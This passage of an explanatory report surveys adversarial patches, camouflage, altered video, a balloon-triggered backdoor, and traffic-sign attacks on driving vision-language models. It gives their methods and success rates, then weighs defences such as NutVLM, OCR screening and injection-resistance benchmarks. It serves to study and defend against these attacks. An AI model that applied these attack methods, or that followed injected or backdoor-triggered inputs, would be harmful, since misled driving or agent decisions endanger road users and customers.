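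Distance removes most of a printed pattern's detail. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed a 512-pixel-wide pattern beside a simulated road. When the car was 10 metres from the crosswalk, the pattern filled 5% to 7% of the image's width, or about 100 to 130 of the camera's 1,920 pixels. One of the models they tested uses images only 336 pixels wide, which would leave the pattern about 20 pixels across. An effective pattern therefore has to rely on large shapes and blocks of colour.

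Attackers deal with these changes through a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of perfecting the patch for one picture, a program looks for the patch p with the lowest average loss over K simulated views:

average loss = [L(p, T₁) + L(p, T₂) + … + L(p, T_K)] / K

Each T is a random change, such as a shift in position or brightness, and L measures how far the model's answer is from the one the attacker wants. The program would keep a pattern that works 60% of the time from all five positions over one that works 90% of the time from one position but 10% of the time from each of the other four, an average of 26%.

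This protects the patch only against the kinds of change its designer simulated. Fernandez's team shifted their patch by a few pixels and varied the brightness by about a tenth, which is far less than the change from noon to dusk.

### Patterns on a bus shelter and a billboard

The team used CARLA, an open driving simulator, to compare three research models whose only sensor is a camera. In one scenario, a car approached a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian was crossing. The patch filled a one-square-metre advertising panel on a bus shelter and was designed to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other scenario, the car travelled at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a patch on a two-metre-wide billboard was designed to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier.

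This black-box attack took about 6,000 queries per patch. The table gives the share of frames in which each model recommended the unsafe action and the share of crosswalk frames in which its description mentioned the pedestrian.

| Model | Unsafe advice, no patch | Unsafe advice, crosswalk patch | Unsafe advice, highway patch | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
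| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

The patches usually made the models leave out the pedestrian, but LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and gave unsafe advice in 68.4%. These add up to more than 100%, so it did both in at least 16.6% of frames. As with the written signs, better detection of pedestrians would not have prevented every error.

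Many driving systems ignore a mistake that lasts for a single frame, but that would not have helped here, because the longest unbroken run of bad advice averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, taken half a second apart. The team's related paper on Dolphins alone, *Physical Adversarial Infrastructure Attacks on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), gives the duration as three to four seconds. At 30 km/h, a car travels 25 to 33 metres in that time, roughly the whole distance from which the bus shelter's patch was visible. The highway figures are harder to accept, because a car at a steady 85 km/h would pass the billboard 3.4 seconds after it came into view, long enough for about seven frames, yet LeapVAD's average run there was 7.8.

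The three models connect pictures to language differently. Dolphins lets its language model weigh different parts of the picture as it writes, OmniDrive converts the picture's vectors with a simple projector, and LeapVAD lists the critical objects before deciding. At distances of 10 to 25 metres, where the decision to brake has to be made, the attack's success rate was 8 to 16 points lower on LeapVAD than on the other two. Over the whole approach, though, the models' combined rates were almost the same, at 73.5% to 76.0%. Because there was only one model of each design, and the models also had different encoders and language models, it's hard to say which feature helped LeapVAD.

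An attacker may not know which model a car uses. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the same group found that this hardly mattered for these three models. A patch designed for one model kept 73% to 91% of its effectiveness on another, and transferred patches still controlled the advice in 64.7% to 79.4% of frames. Transfer was strongest between models with related encoders. OmniDrive's encoder differed most, but it gave the model almost no protection: its vulnerability score was 0.81, compared with 0.82 for Dolphins.

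These experiments measured recommendations rather than collisions, and all of them took place in one simulated town. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the patches still need testing on a closed track.

### Camouflaged cars and altered video

A billboard works only while it is in view from a suitable angle. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead covered an entire simulated car with a pattern, so that some of the pattern would face the camera from any side. They designed it to push the vectors from Dolphins' encoder and projector as far as possible from those of an ordinary car. Because the pattern isn't aimed at particular words, it can work whatever question the model has to answer.

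The camouflage spoiled 78% of the model's driving plans, 56% of its predictions and 28% of its descriptions of the scene. A random pattern spoiled none of them, so unusual paint alone was not enough to mislead the model. The camouflage's average across the three tasks was 54%, compared with 24% for the best earlier camouflage.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers mainly had white-box access, and they placed the camera only 5 or 10 metres from the car. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so a careful driver would follow from much farther back. The attack was less successful at 10 metres than at 5. The camera angles ranged from 22.5 to 67.5 degrees, so the camera presumably looked down on the car, and the attack was weaker at the lowest angle. A car following behind would have an almost level view, so the camouflage might work even less well there.

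*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes a two-step attack on recorded driving videos. The first step altered objects, and the second changed the moving regions so that one frame no longer seemed to follow from the last. On 800 videos, adding the second step raised the attack's success rate from 32.6% to 71% on Video-LLaVA and from 45% to 84.2% on Qwen2.5-VL. It made almost no difference on Dolphins (46.9% and 46.2%), the only one of the three models built for driving.

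An attacker would have to change the video between the camera and the model to do this to a real car, so the result provides little evidence about printed patterns. The measure of success is also weak, because the researchers counted an attack as successful if the new description shared fewer than half its words with the old one. A model could fail this test by replacing "slow down" with "reduce speed", even though the advice is the same.

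### Printed patches on small vehicles

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of physical attacks on driving VLMs. The method starts with a wrong driving decision and uses GPT-4o to write false reasons that would lead to it, such as that a red light is green. It then adjusts the image until CLIP gives it a vector close to that of the false text and CLIP's classification of the scene as safe or unsafe flips. This is meant to corrupt the driving model's perception, prediction and planning together, since an error in only one of them might not affect the final decision.

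The attack had a modest effect on a simulated car when applied digitally. The car's overall driving score fell from 49 to 40 out of 100. The share of the route it completed fell from 59% to 55%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then printed patches and tested their effect on two small robot vehicles, a JetBot and a LIMO, on a model road. Dolphins produced instructions, such as to keep going straight, and another language model converted them into wheel speeds and steering angles. The researchers put the patches on a stop sign and on another small vehicle in the robots' way. The number of runs completed without a collision fell from 13 of 18 without patches to 2 of 18 with them. The JetBot went past the patched stop sign, and the LIMO drove straight into the patched vehicle.

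The drop is too large to blame on luck, even with so few runs. But the robots failed more than a quarter of the time without any attack, and a patch on a stop sign also covers part of the sign. The researchers compared runs with and without patches, so some of the failures might also have happened with a harmless sticker of the same size. The robots also had nothing like a robotaxi's separate safety system to stop them before an obstacle.

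*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attacker who drives in front of an automated car and shows it a series of patches to lead it to a destination of the attacker's choice. Both vehicles obey the traffic rules throughout, so the attack would not trigger a safety system. It worked on 34 of 39 simulated routes, and the researchers also tried it on a DonkeyCar, another small robot vehicle.

Some driving systems resist patches much better than they resist digital perturbations. In *Off the Rails* (2026), patches lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3%, while digital perturbations badly damaged its performance. The researchers attribute this resistance to patches to the limits on what a single patch can do rather than to any general strength of the planner.

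### The red balloon

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the model itself before anyone installs it. The model then behaves normally until a trigger, which can be an everyday object, appears in its input.

In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) imagined a dishonest supplier who sells a driving VLM to a carmaker. They used software to add objects such as balloons, footballs and traffic cones to 3,000 street photos, and rewrote the correct answers to recommend sudden braking or acceleration. They then trained the model on these pairs and the untouched originals, so that it would learn to misbehave only when the object was there. Without the originals, it gave the dangerous answer to almost every picture.

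The researchers tested one tampered model on 100 real photographs of people holding balloons, and it recommended sudden acceleration in 92% of them. The test did not involve a moving vehicle. Unlike a patch, a balloon needs no calculated pattern, and a child could unknowingly trigger the attack by carrying one across the road.

Ordinary testing might not expose the backdoor, because the tampered models' scores on two standard tests of visual question answering barely changed. A long test drive, however, could well reveal that something was wrong. In one larger test, the balloon model also recommended acceleration in 1.1% of street photos with no balloon. At that rate, a car that queried its model once a second would receive such an answer about every minute and a half.

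Retraining the model on 3,000 clean images almost removed a backdoor that used a football as its trigger. Ni and colleagues point out that this takes about as much effort as adapting a clean model, work that a carmaker buys a finished model to avoid. Simulating more distances and angles would not help the carmaker, because the backdoor comes from the supplier. The 92% success rate is not comparable with the rates for patches, because patches mislead models that nobody has tampered with.

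### Four commercial cars on a rooftop

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, but a result from one car is weak evidence about others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from popular brands on the roof of a car park to see whether printed patches could hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign.

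The researchers recreated three published attacks, developed each on two public sign detectors, and drove each car past the signs it could recognise. They tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, with three runs each. The attack never worked in 28 combinations. In the other two, it hid a stop sign from the same car on every run. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original researchers had reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred their attacks to other models.

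Part of the explanation is memory. The team showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch must work at every moment when the car could detect it, while a false sign has to work only once. If a patch succeeds with probability x at each of m separate moments, then:

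chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the first is about 3% and the second about 97%. A reported success rate of 50% could therefore describe an attack that almost never works or one that almost always does.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth car didn't keep the sign in memory and still resisted all six attacks on it. Hiding the sign was also harder in the test than it would be on a road, because the cars were going at 5 mph and had about 22 seconds to detect it from 50 metres away. At 30 mph they would have had less than four. Maps played no part, since no map shows a temporary sign on a roof. On a real street, a car might use a detailed map to account for a stop sign that its camera missed.

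The formulas suggest that false signs are the greater danger, and a later experiment supports this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but like traffic signs to a detector. The pictures succeeded 97% of the time on the sign-recognition systems of two commercial cars. In simulation, they caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time.

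### Does this carry over to cars that use a VLM?

The 6.7% figure doesn't apply to VLMs, because the cars used programs that only detect signs. An attacker has more ways to mislead a VLM, since a pattern can change its description of the whole scene. The high transfer rates among research VLMs also suggest that many VLMs share weaknesses, but a carmaker's private model may resemble the three public models less than they resemble each other.

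The broader lesson that an attack can fool one part of a car without fooling the whole car probably does carry over. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracked objects and planned the route. It also cites work in which patches on the road made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. The detector's error rate alone is therefore not enough to predict how a patch will affect the car's driving.

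A car's memory is less helpful if the first thing it stores is false. LeapVAD, which draws on stored examples of earlier situations, gave the longest runs of bad advice in the CARLA tests, and Fernandez's team suspects its memory was the reason.

Radar and lidar are more promising, but only if the car acts on what they measure. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five programs that merge camera and radar data to detect objects or estimate distance. Disturbing the camera made the results much worse even when the radar worked perfectly, because the programs relied mostly on the camera's much denser information. Disturbing the radar usually did less harm.

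Zhou's team tested blur and lens distortion, not patches, and none of the programs was a VLM. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume that several sensors make a car safe. If one network blends all the data, a misleading picture can outweigh a correct radar reading. A separate program that brakes whenever radar or lidar detects something in the car's path avoids this problem. However, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that attackers can also target lidar and systems that combine sensors.

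### What it takes to cause harm

A misread image can hurt someone only if several other safeguards also fail, and those safeguards differ by type of harm.

| Harm | What the pattern must do | What else must go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | Mislead the model until the car is too close to stop | No separate system or human driver brakes |
| Crash after needless braking | Pass for a sign or hazard once | The vehicle behind is too close or too slow to react |
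| Blocked road | Stop or turn back one car after another | Nobody overrides the cars or removes the pattern |
| Diversion to another place | Influence a series of turns | No passenger or operator notices |

A collision is the hardest outcome to cause. On a dry road at 30 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react needs about 9 metres to stop, so a patch that worked at 25 metres but failed at 15 would leave it enough room. The patches in CARLA were most effective between 10 and 25 metres, so some would have worked for long enough to cause a collision, provided that the VLM controlled the speed and nothing else could apply the brakes.

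Needless braking is much easier to cause. A brief misreading may be enough, and a safety system designed to prevent collisions ahead will not usually stop the car from slowing down. The evidence is also better, since Ma's team fooled the sign recognition in two commercial cars. But those cars might not have braked, because many cars only display the signs they recognise and leave the driving to a person.

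Blocking a road doesn't require a crash, but the pattern has to keep working on every car that arrives, and a fleet operator would soon notice several cars stopping at the same place. None of these studies tested blocking a road this way or documented a criminal using a printed pattern against traffic.

### What the rules require of makers

UN Regulation No. 155, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, requires carmakers to run a certified cybersecurity management system. They must assess, reduce and test for the risks to each type of vehicle, watch for attacks on cars already sold, and report to the authorities at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example with a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A printed patch could reasonably count as this kind of manipulation, although it changes the scene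 rather than the sensor. The regulation does not prescribe any test with patches.

Engineers also use two international standards, ISO/SAE 21434 for cyberattacks and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading an unusual scene. A patch is a deliberate attack on a car whose parts all work properly, so the teams applying the two standards could easily each assume that the other is responsible for it.

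The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require makers to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk to passengers or other road users. That requirement is broad enough to cover a misleading billboard, but it leaves the maker and the approval authority to decide how much testing is enough. The AI Act's duty to protect against inputs designed to cause mistakes does not apply directly to cars, but the European Commission must take it into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

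American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. But the agency can treat a security weakness as a safety defect. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. A printed pattern that reliably made one model of car brake for no reason could lead to a recall on the same grounds, but probably only after someone demonstrated it on that car.

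## Which defences work, and how well?

Training models to ignore instructions hidden in their input has produced the largest measured improvement. Cleaning a picture before the model receives it has achieved little in tests on a driving model. Neither defence helps against a fabricated photograph, so the most dependable protection is to limit what a system can do after a picture has fooled it.

The table lists the defences by where they act, starting with the picture and ending with the system around the model.

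| Defence | What it can stop | What it leaves untouched | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, smoothing, purification | Some perturbations | Legible text, fabricated images | Lost detail |
| Masking suspicious areas | Patches | Fabricated images | May cover something real |
| OCR screening | Written instructions | Perturbations, fabricated images | False alarms on ordinary screenshots |
| Robust training of the encoder | Perturbations | Legible text, fabricated images | Computing time, some accuracy |
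| Training to disregard injected instructions | Visual prompt injection | False labels, fabricated images | Some legitimate instructions ignored |
| Provenance checks and detectors | Fabricated images | Genuine photos with a false story or false text | Honest people doubted |
| Limited permissions, confirmation, independent evidence | Harmful actions, whatever the image | False answers that a person believes | Delay and staff time |

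### Cleaning the picture first

A perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so almost any change to them might break it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median value of its neighbourhood. A purification network redraws the whole image to resemble the clean images it was trained on.

*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with its own on Dolphins, the driving model behind the robot-vehicle crashes. The tests used driving videos altered at four strengths with the same attack method as in those crashes. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine the answers' accuracy, their wording and a grade from a GPT model, averaged over six tasks such as identifying the weather.

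| Defence | Unaltered videos | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.03 | 40.86 |
| JPEG compression | 43.20 | 39.25 |
| Total variation minimisation | 38.15 | 34.20 |
| Median smoothing | 45.25 | 40.05 |
| Purification network | 45.55 | 40.75 |
| NutVLM | 46.83 | 41.74 |

Against the strongest attack, every defence except NutVLM scored lower than using no defence. Total variation minimisation, which smooths away small fluctuations, lowered the score by nearly seven points even on unaltered videos. Peng's team ran the rival methods on their default settings, so better tuning might help them somewhat. Compression did slightly better in Qian and Kang's shopping tests, where it cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 72%, but a 72% success rate would still benefit a merchant who used the attack.

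Resizing has a similar effect to compression, but it can also make hidden instructions visible. Trail of Bits demonstrated this with instructions that appeared only after the software had shrunk the picture. A filter that inspects the original upload will miss them, so screening has to examine the version the model receives.

### How NutVLM works

NutVLM first tries to tell whether somebody has tampered with a frame, and how. A network redraws the frame block by block, and the program measures the error in each block. Unusual content is harder to redraw, so large errors suggest an attack. The program then checks how concentrated the errors are:

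concentration = error in the largest cluster of bad blocks ÷ error in the whole frame

It combines this with a measure of how evenly the errors are spread. A single cluster suggests a patch, while errors scattered across the frame suggest a perturbation.

If the program detects a patch, it covers the area with grey. If it detects a perturbation, it changes the prompt and leaves the frame alone. CLIP, the public encoder, compares the frame with the typed question. When they match poorly, the program moves the question's vector towards the frame's in three small steps, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It converts the result into the nearest tokens in the driving model's vocabulary and adds them to the prompt. The example that Peng and colleagues print is mostly fragments such as "thisvideo" and exclamation marks.

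This second branch is puzzling because CLIP processes the same altered frame as the driving model, and the attack in these tests uses CLIP to design its changes. Moving the question closer to CLIP's output for that frame could therefore reinforce the false content.

The results leave doubt about how well NutVLM defends against attacks. It raised Dolphins' score by an average of 1.06 points across the unaltered videos and all four attack strengths. The gain was 1.80 points on unaltered videos, about twice the 0.88 points against the strongest attack, so the added tokens may simply help Dolphins answer questions. In a separate comparison, the prompt correction averaged 44.99 and grey masking averaged 44.80. But the prompt correction's score at the weakest attack strength is 46.83 in that comparison and 45.71 in the main results. Using the lower figure reduces its average to 44.77, slightly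 below grey masking.

NutVLM did better against patches. On questions about traffic signs, it raised the average GPT grade from 52.48 to 56.31. Masking recovered 2.78 of the 4.71 points lost to the strongest attack. Covering a patch with a warning sign instead of plain grey lowered the average to 49.18, probably because the model could misread the warning sign as well.

Peng and colleagues report an overall improvement of 4.89%, which equals the sum of 1.06 and 3.83, the averages from two different tests. No single test showed an improvement that large.

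The detector sorted driving frames into clean, patched and perturbed with 72% accuracy. It also recognised about 86% of the images in two public collections as attacks, but both collections contain only attacked images, so that figure doesn't measure false alarms. False alarms matter because the detector reacts to unusual content. Unusual things on a road are often the ones a car most needs to see, and a program that covers strange areas with grey might hide one, such as a burning vehicle.

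The prompt correction adds little delay, but the whole system is slow. It processed 0.44 frames a second with the correction and 0.46 without it. At 50 km/h, a car would travel about 32 metres between frames.

### Screening for written instructions

An OCR program can read an uploaded picture and flag text that resembles an instruction. This suits customer service, where product photos rarely need to contain instructions to an AI. Screenshots are harder because they often contain phrases such as "click here to continue", so a strict filter will delay legitimate customers.

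The filter also has to recognise the instruction as text. NVIDIA's security researchers got models to follow instructions given as picture puzzles, such as a printer, a waving person and a globe for "print hello world", which OCR screening misses. A filter looking for commands would also let through a false medical label such as "benign", because it isn't a command. A hospital could block all lettering, but would then lose markings that doctors added for good reasons.

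### Training the encoder

Developers can make the vision encoder harder to disturb by training it on perturbed pictures. For each picture x, a program looks for the change d that moves the encoder's output furthest, then adjusts the encoder f to keep that movement small:

choose f to minimise: the largest distance between f(x + d) and f₀(x), with |dᵢ| ≤ ε

Here f₀ is the original encoder. This defence protects mainly against changes within the limit ε used in training. It does not stop an attack that uses a legible sign, because the improved encoder should still read the sign correctly.

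Calculating an attack for every training picture multiplies the computation required. Peng and colleagues reject this approach for large VLMs for that reason and because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and they leave it out of their comparison. The omission is unfortunate because NutVLM's gain against perturbations was small enough to make a method that needs more computation worth considering.

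### Training the model to disregard injected instructions

The best recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026). The security company Gray Swan collected 1,804 attacks from public competitions, in which people tried to make AI agents leak data, destroy files or send money. It then ran the attacks in 37 scenarios. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once within the given number of attempts.

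| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special safeguards against prompt injection, while the other companies' public versions may have included theirs.

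These averages mask differences between settings. After 15 attempts, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0% when it used software tools and 0.3% in coding, but 4.1% when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Operating a computer is the closest of the three to visual prompt injection, because the agent works from images of the screen, but it is still an imperfect match for a support chatbot reading a customer's photo.

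In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 seldom failed when a prompt-injection attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools or outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A screenshot that a customer forwards from a stranger is outside content.

Anthropic also puts filters around the model. One checks incoming material for injected instructions, and another can block a dangerous action before the agent takes it. In an earlier test of browser agents, an attacker who adapted to the model had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reports that the improved filters cut the attacker's success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% against Claude Opus 4.5, and from 13.8% to 1.9% against Sonnet 4.5. With both kinds of filter, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder.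 That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

Two filters protect best when they miss different attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks independently, 1% get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Anthropic's filters examine different things, which should reduce the overlap in what they miss.

None of this training is aimed at false information, such as the one-word labels that misled Claude Opus 4.7 about moles.

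### What happens after twenty tries?

A defence that stops most attacks can still fail against repeated attempts. If it fails 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Real attempts are not independent, because an attack that fails once in a given situation will often fail there again. In the extreme case, a 5% success rate could mean that the attack always works in one scenario out of 20 and never works in the rest. Twenty attempts at a randomly chosen scenario would then still have only a 5% chance of succeeding even once.

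Published results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates after one, 10 and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports rates for a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that operates a computer through its screen. The last column shows the rates the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Model | 1 attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
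|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

The formula works fairly well for a few attempts but greatly overstates the danger after a hundred. The tests differ, so the rows don't show how much one model improved on another. Still, 63% and 78.6% are too high for anyone to rely on the model alone to guard a payment system.

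How many tries an attacker gets depends on the setting. A dishonest customer can easily open a new chat for each attempt, unless the shop counts suspicious uploads. Someone planting a scan in a hospital archive may get only one chance. Someone using a roadside sign gets a new attempt with every passing car.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence may look strong only because the attacker in the test didn't know about it. An attacker who expects JPEG compression can simulate it when designing a patch. One who knows about NutVLM could search for a pattern that misleads the driving model and that the detector can easily redraw. Peng and colleagues did not test an attack designed to evade NutVLM, so their results are best treated as an upper estimate of the protection it provides.

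Gray Swan's benchmark has a milder form of this problem. It favours attacks that worked on many models. Because attacks are often tuned to the models that people were trying to break, Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions did not target. This makes comparisons fairer, but it means that nobody had tuned these attacks to Fable 5.1.

Adding new attacks to a test can change the result considerably. When Anthropic released Opus 5, its attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%. In September, after 670 attacks and nine scenarios were added, the same model's rate was 4.8%, though the testing rules had also changed slightly. A buyer who relied on the first figure would have underestimated the risk by more than half.

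Safeguards can also become less effective when an attacker keeps trying. According to VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, they reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so a patient attacker would still succeed more often than not.

### A vision model that only describes

A customer-support system can keep pictures away from the model that makes decisions. *MindFlow* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an online-shopping agent built this way. The planning model receives a short placeholder such as "[Image 1]" instead of the picture. If it needs details from the picture, it sends a vision model a narrow request, such as for a description of the damage. The vision model replies in text, which the planning model uses alongside order records and shop policy.

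This arrangement was designed for accuracy rather than security. It was tested on 53 simulated customer-service tasks, 18 of them with images. With Doubao models, it succeeded about twice as often as letting a vision model plan everything, and with Qwen models about three times as often. The placeholders also cut the average time for tasks with images from 11.59 to 5.93 seconds. Shops therefore have reasons besides security to adopt the design.

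Gong and colleagues did not test prompt injection, and injected text could still get through, as it could in Fin's descriptions. If the vision model copied an instruction from the photo into its damage description, the planner would receive it as ordinary text, without the image to suggest where it came from.

The design does make a stricter defence possible. A shop could require the vision model to return only a few fixed fields:

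- damaged: yes, no or unclear
- part: one item from the shop's list
- order number: digits only

A program would discard anything else, so an injected sentence would not reach the planner. The attacker could still make the first field wrong, but he would not gain control over the planner. The agent would be less flexible, since it would lose error messages and other details that customers send screenshots to show. Neither version would stop a fabricated photo.

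### Designing for a model that fails

Practitioners have largely accepted that some attacks will succeed. In August, OWASP (2026), a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, released the latest edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection is again first, and the entry now covers instructions inside images. OWASP advises assuming that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and restricting what the model can do and where its output can go, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

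Expert votes counted for three-quarters of OWASP's ranking and a record of 6,639 classified incidents for one-quarter, according to Respan (2026), which sells security testing for AI agents. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks become public. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried it or victims seldom noticed.

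The case for limiting permissions doesn't depend on which explanation is right. A rough measure of the risk from each attempt is:

expected loss = chance of success × the most the agent can lose

An agent that can refund $1,500 and fails 5% of the time has an expected loss of $75 per attempt. Training that cuts the failure rate to 1% reduces that to $15. Capping refunds at $60 instead reduces it to $3 without improving the model, and the cap also limits losses from perturbations and fabricated photos.

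OWASP breaks excessive agency down into too many functions, too many permissions and too much freedom to act. The risk has risen from sixth to third on its list. An agent that only needs to read a mailbox shouldn't be able to send from it. Respan's account of the guidance also recommends having ordinary software with fixed rules recheck each sensitive action just before it happens. Gorgias's conditions based on stored order data are one example.

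Asking a person to confirm an action helps only if that person has accurate information and no interest in approving a harmful action. The confirmation screen should take the recipient and the amount directly from the payment system, since a manipulated model could write a reassuring summary of a harmful transfer. A customer committing fraud will confirm his own refund, so refunds need approval from a member of staff or independent evidence. These checks cause delays, and staff who approve hundreds of harmless requests a day may stop reading them.

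Verification rules can also reduce losses without improving the model's visual perception, as they did for GPT-5.6-Sol in the Multimodal-SEA tests. The same rules barely helped another model, which is a good reason to enforce them in software wherever possible.

### Checking where a photograph came from

Provenance marks record a picture's origin. A camera or editing program can attach a signed record of how the file was made, and software can check whether the file has changed since. An image generator can also embed a watermark in the pixels. A valid signature is strong evidence that a file came from a particular device, but not that the scene was genuine.

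Missing records are the main source of error for signatures. Suppose 60% of honest customers' photos reach a shop with their record intact, and the rest lose it when an app compresses the file. A shop that refused every photo without a record would turn away 400 of every 1,000 honest claims. Finding a watermark is good evidence that a picture is artificial, but a picture without one may also be artificial, because the generator may not have added a watermark or the customer may have removed it.

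Detectors look for signs of fabrication in the image, but their error rates are too high for automatic decisions. In the study that RSNA described, general AI models correctly classified between 52% and 89% of X-rays as real or fake. The agents in Multimodal-SEA missed between 22% and 62% of forged items. Neither test included specialised detection software, which may do better on images from generators it was trained to detect.

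A shop can calculate how low a detector's false-alarm rate must be for most of its flags to be right. In the earlier example of 1,000 damage claims, the detector caught 16 of the 20 fakes, but most of its flags were wrong because it also flagged 5% of the 980 honest claims. It would have to flag fewer than 16 honest claims, a rate of about 1.6%. A less accurate detector can still help a shop decide whom to ask for a second photo, as long as the shop never refuses a claim because of a flag alone.

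### Choosing defences for each setting

A shop has the most freedom in choosing defences, because customers can wait a minute and most pictures don't need to contain instructions. It can have a model describe each picture in fixed fields, cap automatic refunds, check order records and send expensive claims to staff. Counting suspicious uploads per account would also limit repeated attempts.

A hospital can control where its images come from, so it can attach digital signatures at the scanner. These would expose most later changes, including false text and perturbations, and would barely delay staff once the system works. They don't protect a patient who uploads a photo to a public chatbot. Protective prompts are a poor substitute, since the false-alarm rate in the brain-scan tests remained at 0.67 when they were used. Having a doctor read the scan independently protects the patient better,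 but takes longer.

A car has no time to ask for confirmation and can't ignore every sign. Masking suspected patches may help if it doesn't hide real hazards. But a model that processes one frame every two seconds can't be the only thing controlling the brakes, so braking needs a separate system that acts on radar or lidar regardless of the VLM's output. Less urgent decisions, such as whether a road is closed, can wait for a remote operator if the car has stopped somewhere safe, though requests that are too frequent will require many operators and annoy passengers.
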